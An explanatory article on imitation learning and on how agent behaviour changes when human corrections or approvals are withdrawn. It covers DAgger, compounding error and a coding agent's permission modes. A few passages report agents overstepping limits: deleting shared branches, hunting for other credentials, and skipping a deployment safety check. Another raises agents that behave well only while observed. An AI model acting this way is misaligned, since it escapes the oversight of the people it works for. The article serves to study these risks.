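# What happens to agent behaviour when human corrections are withdrawn

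## What it means to withdraw corrections from an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that carries out a task by choosing an action, observing the outcome, and then choosing the next action. Many agents learn or work while people correct them by labelling their actions, taking over from them, or blocking an action. Withdrawing corrections means reducing or ending them, either all at once or in stages.

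An everyday example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands on a user's machine. In Manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*. Suppose a developer asks for a bug fix and reads every request. She refuses a command that would delete the wrong directory and explains which one she meant, and the agent carries on from there. After an hour of harmless requests, she picks the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" and turns to other work. A second model now reviews the agent's actions in her place. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode by default. Users also shift this way over months. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from Anthropic's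 data that new users approve each step, while experienced ones let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The model does not change when the developer leaves, but its behaviour may get worse without her corrections. In particular, one uncaught mistake may make the next one more likely. If it does, the damage grows with the length of the task, and a short unsupervised trial will understate it.

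### The vocabulary of imitation learning

The terms used to discuss this question come from imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from someone who can already do the task.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. A self-driving car's policy might turn a camera image into a steering angle. A coding agent's policy is the language model, which takes in the text so far and produces the next command. The state is the situation the agent acts on, such as the car's position and speed, or the project's files and everything in the coding agent's context. A trajectory is one attempt at a task, from the first state and action to the last. The horizon, written T, is the number of steps in the task. Ten minutes of driving at ten steering decisions a second has a horizon of 6,000. Software tasks take fewer steps. Lauffer, Deng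 and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, put the upper end at about 80 turns.

The expert is whoever supplies corrections, and the learner is the agent that receives them. A correction is any expert input that changes what the learner does or learns. In most experiments with language models, the expert is a stronger model rather than a person. In one session that Lauffer and colleagues recorded, the learner, a weaker model, spent 29 turns failing to find the source of a bug. The expert, a stronger model, then took over the session, found the bug, and wrote and tested a patch that fixed it.

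Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a learner. An expert does the task, a recorder stores each state with the expert's action, and the learner is trained to take the same action in the same state. The learner gets no feedback on its own attempts. For a self-driving car, the data are camera frames paired with a human driver's steering; for a coding agent, they are transcripts of a stronger model fixing bugs.

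A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few frames from the edge of the road. A learner trained on these recordings that drifts a little sees a view it has little data for, steers less accurately, and drifts further. Covariate shift is the difference between the states seen in training and the states the learner reaches when it acts alone. Compounding error occurs when one mistake makes later mistakes more likely. Covariate shift need not lead to compounding error, since a car in an unfamiliar part of the lane may still steer back.

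Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the problem as a gap between two averages of the learner's error over T steps. Behaviour cloning reduces the average error over the states the expert visits, but performance in use depends on the average over the states the learner itself reaches. A low error on the expert's states does not guarantee a low error on the learner's, and in the worst case the total number of mistakes grows faster than T. A designer cannot collect the learner's states in advance, because they depend on the policy, which changes with every round of training.

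On-policy data come from states that the learner reached. In driving, they could be frames from the learner's own wobbly drives, with a human labelling each frame with the right steering angle. In coding, they could be a weak model's attempt at a task, with the command a stronger model would issue at each turn. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the method Ross and his co-authors proposed, collects on-policy data.

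### An agent's own output as part of its state

A car that returns to the middle of the lane is, for most purposes, back where it was. A language-model agent has no such easy way back. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define its state as the whole interaction history. If x is the user's request, a₁ and a₂ the agent's first two actions and o₁ and o₂ what came back from the environment, then the state at the third turn is

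s₃ = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂).

An action here can include the agent's written reasoning as well as its command. A wrong guess in a₁ about which file contains the bug therefore stays in every later state, even if the agent hasn't changed any files. Lauffer and colleagues point out that covariate shift can arise through the agent's own earlier text as well as through the codebase. Undoing a bad edit restores the files but doesn't remove the edit from the agent's history.

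Something similar can happen in driving when the policy receives its own last action as an input. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car learning to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one instant is nearly always braking at the next, so the policy learns to rely on the previous action to predict the current one. Once the car drives itself, a single mistaken press of the brake becomes an input to the next decision, and the policy brakes again. The mistake affects later decisions both by changing the world (the car is now slower) and by entering the policy's input directly. A language-model agent's mistakes can always affect its later decisions in the second way.

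Text generation researchers call the same mismatch exposure bias. A language model learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote, but must then continue text that it wrote itself. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) analyses this as a case of imitation learning.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason why a model's own actions can mislead it when they become part of its input. Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. A model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box. In those records, the opening of box 1 is perfect evidence that the prize is in box 1. The model then has to choose without the expert's knowledge, and picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it predicts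 the prize with probability 1, when the correct probability is ½. The remedy is to treat a self-chosen action as an intervention, which is not evidence of where the prize was, and to learn only from what the model observes after acting. A coding agent trained on a stronger model's transcripts could make the same mistake by treating its own guess about a file as evidence that the bug is there. The risk is smaller when the model can observe enough to work out what the expert knew.

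*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tendency called self-conditioning, in which a language model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

### Three kinds of withdrawal

People use similar words for three different events, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

When training ends, the expert stops providing labels and the policy runs alone. The expert influenced the learner only through data, so behaviour worsens in states the data don't cover. The learner makes a small mistake, lands in a state where it has nothing to copy, and makes a larger one. Bad demonstrations also cause errors, because if the human driver brakes late, a perfect copy brakes late too. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning (2025)* discusses both problems under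 covariate shift, but they need different fixes. Labelling more of the learner's own states helps with the data gap but not when the driver's labels are wrong.

One way to withdraw corrections is to stop blocking an agent's actions or taking over from it. Some agents learn by trial and error, from rewards, while a safety filter (called a "shield" in the literature) blocks actions judged unsafe before they take effect. The agent never experiences the consequences of a blocked action, such as a crash, so it may have little reason to stop choosing that action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) expect an agent to be "overly reliant" on the filter when it is suddenly switched off. Their alternative is to apply the filter with a probability that falls over time, so that an unsafe action sometimes goes through and brings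 a negative reward.

A simpler fix, penalising the agent for every blocked action, may not be enough. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning (2022)* suggests that this may make the safety goal harder to learn, because the penalty falls on an action that could lead to trouble later, some distance from the action that would actually cause it. Takeovers can leave a similar gap in what the agent learns. A safety driver who grabs the wheel whenever the car nears the verge also cuts short the situations in which the learner could have practised recovery. In all these cases, the agent can act unsafely after withdrawal without having made an earlier mistake, because it never learned to act safely without the protection.

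**A human stops approving the actions of an unchanged model.** This leaves no new gap in the model's training, but nobody now screens the actions it proposes. If the agent proposes a harmful command once in 200 steps, that rate can stay the same and the harm still rises from almost nothing, because the commands now run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of what an approver might stop. An agent asked to clean up old branches listed the branches on the shared server and issued a delete. Another hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A third retried a failed deployment with a flag that skips the safety check.

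The error can then compound, because the agent makes its next decision from a server that is missing branches. The approver's refusals also gave the agent information. A reply such as "Only the local branches" stays in the history and shapes later turns, and an agent that nobody refuses never receives it. Withdrawal can begin before anyone changes a setting. Anthropic describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve.

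### Poor behaviour with other causes

An agent may do badly alone because it was never competent. If it cannot write a correct database query from a clean start, it is as likely to fail on its first query without the corrector as on its fiftieth. One way to check is to hold some of the expert's recordings out of training and measure the learner's error on them. Spencer and colleagues report that practitioners have repeatedly seen policies with low held-out error perform badly in use. This is evidence against incompetence on the states the expert visited, but it does not prove compounding error, because a faithful copy of a bad driver would also have low held-out error.

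Alternatively, an agent's behaviour might depend on whether anyone appears to be watching. It might act well under supervision and pursue some other goal without it. Anthropic distinguishes a model with a goal of its own from honest mistakes, overeager attempts to help, and hijacking by hostile text the agent has read. Because the defence in all four cases is to block the action, a list of blocked actions does not show which cause was at work.

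The timing of the change in behaviour is a better clue to its cause. An agent that is sensitive to observation could behave differently from the first unsupervised step, even in a familiar state and before anything has gone wrong. Compounding error requires an earlier mistake, and it should appear even when someone is watching, as long as they never intervene. What follows is about compounding error, but a test for it has to rule out incompetence and sensitivity to observation as rival explanations.

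A single failure is seldom enough to identify its cause. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The miss could have come from an outdated estimate of the cup's position, an unsuitable grip, or a movement made too late.

### What a good test needs

The basic comparison is between an agent's behaviour on the same tasks with and without corrections. The agent receives no training between the two conditions. The instructions should also match, because a prompt that announces the supervisor's absence would make it hard to separate the effect of losing corrections from any sensitivity the agent has to being observed.

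Any measure of how an agent's behaviour changes when corrections are withdrawn must track the agent's own choices. If an expert takes over halfway through a task, the result is partly the expert's work, so the success rate will fall once the expert leaves even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Counting every action the agent proposes, including blocked ones, avoids this problem. The number of interventions alone is hard to interpret because it is low both when the agent needs no help and when nobody is offering any.

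Success usually falls as tasks get longer, but this can happen without errors compounding. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes a simpler model, in which the risk of failure is constant throughout the task. If each step carries a 1% risk regardless of what happened before, the agent completes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of 100-step tasks and about 13% of 200-step tasks.

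The exact shape of the curve does not settle it either. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) studies the hazard, which is the risk that an attempt fails at the next moment given that it has survived so far. The attempts that survive longest tend to be those on easy tasks, so the average hazard can appear to fall even if the hazard within every task is constant or rising. Zhao proves that no curve from the two families commonly used for such data can rule out a rising hazard within tasks.

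Better data can narrow the possibilities. Repeated runs of one task help distinguish a hard task from an unlucky attempt. Checkpoints record whether the work is still correct partway through, for example after step 24. The most useful data come from running the same task at two lengths, with the short version identical to the first 24 steps of the long one. This tests the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps on their own, which usually cannot be checked from end-of-task results.

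Zhao's step-level measure stops at the first error, but a test for compounding has to keep scoring after it. The test also cannot just compare attempts that went wrong early with attempts that did not, since the early failures may come from harder tasks. A cleaner design copies one attempt at the moment of the mistake, corrects the mistake in only one copy, and lets the same agent continue both. With a simulated car, that means putting one copy back in the middle of the lane and leaving the other at the edge. With a coding agent, repairing the files still leaves the wrong command in the agent's context. The experimenter can repair only the files, which isolates the effect of the damaged code, or also delete the command from the history, which removes both routes by which the mistake could cause the next one.

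## Simulated drivers: copying an expert compared with being corrected by one

The problem first appeared on real roads, before the best-known early experiments, in which agents drove in video games. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes how he trained it on computer-generated pictures of roads. His later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reports that the van managed 3.5 miles an hour along a path through the campus woods, but that this training had drawbacks. Generating the 1,200 pictures took about six hours of computing, and a network trained on gentle curves had trouble with a sharp one.

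His replacement was behaviour cloning, in which the network learned from 30-by-32-pixel camera images while a person drove. Pomerleau saw two weaknesses in this method. The training data lacked examples of recovering from mistakes, and the many nearly identical images from a long straight stretch could make the network lose its ability to take bends.

He created the missing examples of recovery artificially. Software shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres off its line. It then adjusted the driver's steering to match each shifted view. To stop the network forgetting, he kept a store of 200 scenes. Each new batch of 15 replaced the ten that the network already handled best and five more chosen at random, which also removed moments when the driver had steered badly. After about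 five minutes of human driving at 4 miles an hour, the network could drive alone at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

The method relies on simple geometry. From one picture of a road, software can work out roughly how the road would look if the van were half a metre further left, and how the van should steer from there. Few other tasks allow this. For example, software can't tell from a recording of a skilled game player what the screen would show after a badly timed jump, or which buttons the player would then press. For such tasks, somebody has to let the learner make the mistake and ask the expert what to do next.

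### Why mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad plain copying can get. Suppose every step of a task costs between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost over T steps when policy π acts. Write π* for the expert's policy. Let ε be the learner's chance per step of choosing a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. This is the error rate that a test on held-out recordings estimates. Then

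J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

If each mistake added cost only at the step where it happened, the total extra cost would be at most Tε. The second factor of T appears because the proof, restated in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019), counts the maximum cost of 1 at every step after the first mistake, when the learner could be in any state. Before then, the learner is in states the expert could have reached, and any extra cost comes from a mistake at the current step. If εᵢ is the error rate at step i, the chance of having made a mistake by step t is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ. That sum can't exceed Tε, because the average of all the εᵢ is ε. So each of the T steps adds at most Tε, and the total is at most T²ε.

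Some tasks do reach this limit. For example, a driver might have to take the correct fork at the start and then only keep going, with no way back from the wrong road. Over 100 steps, a learner with an average error rate of 0.1% could make all its errors at the fork, where it would go wrong 10% of the time. A wrong turn loses all 100 steps, so the expected loss is 10 steps, which equals T²ε. If someone put the learner back on the right road after one step, the expected loss would be 0.1 steps.

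The fork also shows a weakness in the bound, which depends on the learner's error rate but does not account for how much data the learner needs to reach that rate. A single recording of the expert would show which way to turn. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) notes that one expert trajectory is also enough to learn Ross and Bagnell's own example perfectly. Later theory takes the amount of data into account and reaches different results.

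The bound also depends on how the task is scored. If a penalty can occur only at the last step, as when a run passes or fails, *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* derives a bound of Tε. A benchmark that records only whether a coding agent's final patch works can therefore miss quadratic growth in the number of wrong steps.

### One policy, with and without correction

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal version of the argument, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first error, and every later step is also wrong. The probability that step t is wrong is then 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and the expected number of wrong steps is the sum of these probabilities. If an expert instead corrects every error before the next step, the policy starts each step on track, so the expected number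 of wrong steps is 1% of all steps.

| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if an expert corrects each error at once | Wrong steps if the policy never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 |

Both columns use the same policy. Over 100 steps, withdrawing the expert raises the expected number of wrong steps from 1 to 37. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the expected number with the expert and triples it without. In a ten-step trial, the expected numbers differ by less than half a step.

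Without corrections, the total number of errors grows close to quadratically with task length only while a first error is still unlikely. Doubling the task from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the total by 3.7. On very long tasks, nearly every step is wrong, and since a policy can make at most one error per step, the total grows in proportion to the length.

Never recovering is an extreme assumption. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen (2006) in which a policy sometimes recovers by luck. The task is like predicting a string of black and white beads in which each bead's colour follows from the one before. A predictor that relies on its own last answer stays wrong after one slip until a second slip puts it right. With the same 1% error rate, the formula for this example gives about 29 wrong answers in 100 and 76 in 200, so the total still grows much faster than the length.

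Mistakes are easier to recover from in most driving than in either example. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) suggests reading T as an effective horizon instead of the number of decisions. The effective horizon is how long one mistake can affect what follows. If a car that drifts is back in its lane within 30 steering decisions, an hour of driving is closer to many tasks of 30 steps than to one task of many thousands.

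### From gradual replacement to DAgger

Ross and Bagnell proposed two training methods in which control passes gradually from the expert to the learner. In forward training, the learner has a separate policy for each step. To train the policy for step 50, the learner drives the first 49 steps with the policies it already has, and the expert then chooses the next action, which becomes the training example. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of states it will meet in use, including those caused by earlier mistakes. The method is impractical for long tasks because a lap of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 policies, trained in order.

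Their other method, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), starts with the expert making every decision. Each round trains a new policy and gives it part of the expert's share of the decisions. With the setting Ross and colleagues used in their experiments, the expert still makes about 12% of the decisions after 20 rounds. The final policy removes the expert, divides the expert's share among the learned policies, and chooses one of them at random at each step. The update rule gives early policies the largest shares, so the one trained purely on the expert's own driving makes about 11% of the decisions, while the newest, which benefits from all the earlier rounds, makes under 2%.

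DAgger avoids this by ending with a single policy. It works in rounds:

1. The expert and the learner share control. At each step the expert acts with probability β, the mixing rate, and the learner acts otherwise. In the first round β is usually 1, so the expert drives alone.
2. For every state in the run, the expert labels the action it would take, whoever was in control.
3. The new labels join the labels from all earlier rounds.
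4. The learner trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The next round begins with the new policy and a lower β. After the last round, the designer keeps whichever policy did best on a validation test.

Bagnell stresses that when the learner is driving, the system records the expert's correction but doesn't carry it out. If the learner steers towards the edge of the track and the expert indicates a hard left, the kart continues towards the edge. The next few images show the view from there, each paired with the expert's correction. If the expert took over, that sequence would end sooner. Keeping the data from earlier rounds stops the learner from forgetting what it learned in them, much as Pomerleau's store of scenes did.

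The underlying idea is still in use. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon thesis covering robots and language models, starts from the same problem and remedy.

### What DAgger guarantees, and on what conditions

Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies DAgger produces satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant.

Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected over N rounds, and u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately. When u is small and doesn't depend on the task length T, the extra cost grows in proportion to T rather than to T².

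The term u comes from comparing two runs. In one, the learner drives the first 40 steps and the expert drives the rest. In the other, the expert takes over after step 39. The runs differ only in who chooses the action at step 40. If the learner chooses the same action as the expert would, the costs are equal, and otherwise they differ by at most u. Moving the handover one step later at a time turns an all-expert run into an all-learner run in T moves. Each move adds at most u times the learner's chance of error at that step to the expected cost.

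So the guarantee depends on how easily the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. If a kart wobbles towards the verge, a second or two of good steering corrects it, so u is small. If the kart can fall off the track and stay off, one mistake loses the rest of the lap, u is on the order of T, and the bound is quadratic again. An agent that deletes files with no backup is in much the same position. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* confirms that, in the worst case, querying an expert can't improve on behaviour cloning.

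The proof that such a policy exists comes from online learning, the study of forecasters who repeatedly make a choice and then see its loss. A no-regret method is one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In DAgger, each round of driving can be treated as one trial, where the choice is a policy and the loss is its disagreement with the expert on the states visited in that round. Retraining on all the data picks the policy that would have done best so far, which is a no-regret strategy for certain kinds of loss. Once the expert stops sharing control, the states in each round are those the learner reaches by its own driving. The policies' average error on their own states therefore approaches ε_N, and at least one policy must do as well as the average. Bagnell notes that it need not be the last one, though in practice the last is often good enough.

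ε_N may still be large, because the learner now has to handle situations from both the expert's tidy driving and its own messy attempts, and one policy may not be able to do both. DAgger's bound also isn't necessarily lower than behaviour cloning's, because behaviour cloning's error rate is measured on the expert's states and DAgger's on the states visited during its training. According to Bagnell, either the combined data becomes too hard to fit or some round produces a good policy. The proof also needs a loss with a suitable mathematical shape, which he says researchers had established for simple models such as linear predictors. For the large neural networks in language-model agents, the case for DAgger rests on experiments.

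### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in three settings. One was Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game in which the computer had to learn from a human expert's steering to drive a kart at a fixed speed around a track floating in space. The kart could fall off at any point, and the game then put it back in the middle of the track. Every method used the same linear controller, which turned the pixels of a shrunken game image into a steering angle five times a second. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images. In DAgger, the human steered only in the first round and labelled the learner's driving in the other 19.

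By Bagnell's account, the behaviour-cloning kart fell off the track three or four times a lap, and more laps of expert driving did not help because they were too alike to show the learner how to recover. Ross and colleagues found that a kart trained with SMILe still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training. The kart trained with DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

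This is good evidence that covariate shift caused the falls. The linear controller was strong enough to drive the track, since DAgger succeeded with it. The learner hadn't simply memorised its training images either, since Bagnell reports that its error on held-out images of expert driving was close to its training error. The difference between the methods was which states the expert had labelled. The test covered only one track, though, and returning a fallen kart to the middle cut short the consequences of each mistake.

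The expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of future moves. The learner saw only features of recent images, Mario's last six actions and a few facts about his condition, and decided which of four buttons to press. Each round added 5,000 examples. The researchers measured how far Mario got in randomly generated levels about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

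Under behaviour cloning, Mario typically failed by standing pressed against an obstacle until time ran out. The planner always jumped from a good distance away, so its recordings contained no examples of getting over an obstacle from right beside it. Training on more of these recordings did not improve performance. DAgger's learner also got stuck in early rounds, but it received labels for those positions and learned to jump free. Its best version averaged 3,030 units, about 70% of a level. DAgger also outperformed SMILe and SEARN, an earlier method that likewise mixes old and new policies.

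The handwriting task, with about 6,600 words and 52,000 characters, is the closest of the three to text generation. A program read each word letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. The correct spelling served as the expert. A program that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained the program on its own guesses, raised it to 85.5%.

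That amounts to removing about one error in eight, far less than the change in Super Tux Kart. The words average eight letters, which leaves little room for errors to build up, and a wrong guess doesn't alter the image of the next letter. Ross and colleagues point out that the program's earlier output affects only a small part of its input. An agent whose next step depends heavily on its own previous work gets less new evidence to help it correct its mistakes.

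Bagnell also describes a flying robot that learned with DAgger to steer between trees almost as well as a human pilot. Its remaining crashes happened when it dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. More labels on the same images would not have fixed this, because the controller had no memory of what had left its view.

### The mixing rate as a withdrawal schedule

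Lowering β from round to round withdraws the expert, and Ross and colleagues compared several schedules for doing this in Super Mario Bros. In the most abrupt, the expert acted throughout the first round and not at all afterwards. In the others, they multiplied the expert's share by a constant each round, trying constants from 0.1 to 0.9.

Halving the expert's share each round gave the best result, 3,030 units against 2,980 for the abrupt schedule, a difference of under 2% that the researchers call slight. They tentatively suggest that when the expert left at once, the early learner spent much of its time stuck in one place and filled the data with near-copies of the same scene, whereas occasional expert actions freed Mario to reach more varied situations. Keeping the expert longer, by multiplying its share by 0.9 each round, made learning much slower, and performance was still rising when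 the experiment ended after 20 rounds.

The theory suggests why lowering β slowly gives worse results. The states in a shared run resemble those the learner would reach alone only if β is well below 1/T, so that most runs contain no expert action. A Mario level takes about 150 steps. Under the 0.9 schedule, the expert still acted on 13.5% of steps in the final round, or about 20 times in a full level, and each action could rescue Mario from a position the learner would otherwise have had to escape. Even if the expert acted on only 1% of steps, only about one run in five would contain no expert action. The proof therefore requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero.

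All of these schedules withdraw the expert's control, but the expert still labels every state in every round until training ends. By then the learner has usually been acting alone, or nearly alone, for many rounds, so the situations it meets change little when training ends. The experiments don't show what would happen if the expert labelled progressively fewer states during training, which would save far more of a human supervisor's time.

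## When errors grow with the length of a task and when they do not

Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound describes a worst case, and theorists have since disagreed about when it applies. If the learner chooses from a fixed list of actions and can copy the expert exactly, task length may not matter at all. If its actions are continuous, like a steering angle, errors can grow far faster than T². If the learner is too small to copy the expert, querying the expert during training can help for reasons that have little to do with task length.

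### Counting bad trajectories instead of bad steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reanalysed behaviour cloning for a learner that has n complete recordings of an expert. They assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates the learner can choose from, a set written Π, and that the total reward for a trajectory lies between 0 and R however long the trajectory is. In the simplest case, the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The learner trains with logarithmic loss, which adds up log(1/p) over the recorded steps, where p is the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. If J(π) now stands for expected total reward instead of cost, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained policy π̂ satisfies

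J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The horizon T does not appear.

The proof uses the probability that learner and expert disagree at any point in a trajectory, instead of the share of steps on which they disagree. If the expert acts while the system records what the learner would have done, the run up to the first disagreement is the same as it would be with the learner acting. The probability of at least one disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them acts, so a rate measured on the expert's recordings also applies to the learner's own runs. A per-step error rate doesn't, because after the first disagreement the learner may be in states the expert never visits. The learner loses at most R on a trajectory with a disagreement and nothing on one without.

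The last step is to show that few trajectories contain a disagreement. If a candidate policy would disagree with the expert on a fraction p of trajectories, the chance that it matches all n recordings is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. With a million candidates and 1,000 recordings, we can be 99% sure that every candidate matching all the recordings disagrees with the expert on fewer than 2% of trajectories, whether a trajectory has ten steps or ten thousand. This argument requires the learned policy to match every recording. If the learner instead minimises the number of wrong actions and a little training error remains, the loss in use can still be T times larger. Minimising logarithmic loss avoids that factor.

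The quadratic bound still holds for a given per-step error rate ε. Suppose a learner errs on 1% of steps in 100-step tasks. It might go wrong on every step of one trajectory in a hundred, which loses an average of one step per trajectory. Or it might make one early mistake in every trajectory and never recover, losing nearly all 100 steps. The bound has to allow for the second possibility because ε is the same in both. But a learner that errs in every trajectory would contradict nearly all of its training recordings, so a learner that fits its recordings is very unlikely to behave that way.

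How the guaranteed loss grows with T still depends on the scoring and on whether one policy handles every step:

| Scoring | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail at the end | No growth | Proportional to T |
| Up to one point per step | Proportional to T | Proportional to T² |

A language model uses the same weights at every step, so the middle column applies. For such policies, Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert on the learner's own states can't improve the growth rate in general, even if every mistake is easy to undo. DAgger keeps its advantage when each step has its own policy. An expert who acts partly at random, as a language model usually does, is harder to copy, and the gap shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n. With pass-or-fail scoring, the gap still doesn't depend on T.

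In their experiments, the experts were neural networks, and each learner had the same architecture as its expert, so the learner could in principle copy the expert exactly. The tasks included a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider. The researchers raised the task length T from 50 to 500 and rescaled rewards to keep the total constant. The learner's shortfall stayed roughly flat in the walking task and shrank slightly in Beamrider. They suggest this happened because longer recordings contained more data.

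A small language model that had to close brackets in the right order did worse as the strings of brackets got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, because longer strings require a more complex policy and therefore a larger set of candidate policies, Π. They found a milder version of this effect in a car-racing game. This matters for coding agents because longer software tasks are usually harder too.

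### Why continuous actions are different

A learner can't match a steering angle exactly, as it can a token or a button press. If the expert turns the wheel 3 degrees and the learner turns it 3.01, they disagree, and this will happen on practically every trajectory. Counting trajectories without a disagreement is then useless, and the important question is whether small differences shrink or grow.

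Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that they can grow exponentially even in systems that look forgiving. In their setting, the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small push shrinks by a constant factor at each step. This is true both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. The learner sees only recordings and doesn't know how the system responds to actions. For some such systems, every smooth policy the learner could adopt has an error in use of at least a constant times

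1.05ᵀ × ε,

up to a fixed ceiling, where ε is roughly the smallest error achievable on the expert's own states. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The result applies however the learner was trained, and it still holds if the policy adds random noise, provided the noise is the same in every state.

In a one-dimensional example from the paper, a small error x turns into either 1.1x or −1.1x at the next step, plus whatever adjustment the learner makes. The learner can't tell which from the recordings, because the expert never made that error. A smooth policy responds to a small error with some fixed multiple of it, kx, so the error is multiplied by either 1.1 + k or −1.1 + k. No choice of k makes both of these smaller than 1 in size. For example, k = −1.1 removes the error in the first case but more than doubles it at every step in the second.

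This toy system is unstable without control, but the full proof creates the same dilemma with two stable systems that look identical in the recordings. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would not copy the expert in the states the recordings cover. Any smooth policy that does copy the expert there destabilises one of the two. In simulations of such a system, behaviour cloning's error when controlling the system rose during training, while its error on held-out recordings fell. Random inputs did better than every trained policy.

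If the system can be unstable without the expert, error can double at every step, so an error of one in a million becomes large within about 20 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for some systems with enough dimensions, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert avoids this growth, even if the policy has a memory or uses randomness.

### What better data and richer policies can do

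The expert in these constructions stays on a narrow path, so its recordings contain no information about how to correct a deviation. Simchowitz and colleagues show that behaviour cloning works much better if the expert's states smoothly cover the region around the path. Small random disturbances during the demonstrations can produce this coverage. If the expert's control is also stable and both policies are smooth, the error in use is at most proportional to T times the training error, plus a term for gaps in the coverage. Pomerleau's sideways-shifted camera images served a similar purpose.

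Richer policies can also help in systems that are stable by themselves. In the one-dimensional example, a policy that alternates between adding 1.1x and subtracting it removes the error within two steps, because one of the two actions must be correct. A policy with memory can compare the last two states and work out which action is correct. Roboticists already use action chunking, in which the learner chooses several actions at once and carries them out before observing the state again. In the researchers' simulation, chunking avoided exponential growth, which they attribute to the system's own stability during each chunk. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines richer action sequences and wider data as remedies.

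Chunking may help real robots mainly by making up for the learner's lack of memory, rather than by limiting compounding errors. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a leg to a table, using a scripted expert whose choices depended only on what the robot could see. With 100 demonstrations, the learner did best when it carried out four actions at a time, a sign that compounding errors mattered. With 200 or more, it did best or nearly best when it looked again after every action. Human demonstrators also rely on memory, and learners trained on their recordings still benefited from chunking. Giving those learners a longer history largely removed the benefit. So the exponential result shows what can go wrong, but it doesn't explain most of what these experiments measured.

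Some robots now run on models that turn continuous movements into tokens, and the more favourable discrete theory applies to them only partly. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, show that the rounding error from this conversion grows only polynomially with T if the system is stable and the policy's choices change gradually from one state to the next. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that without such conditions, rounding errors can compound exponentially.

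### Learners that cannot copy the expert

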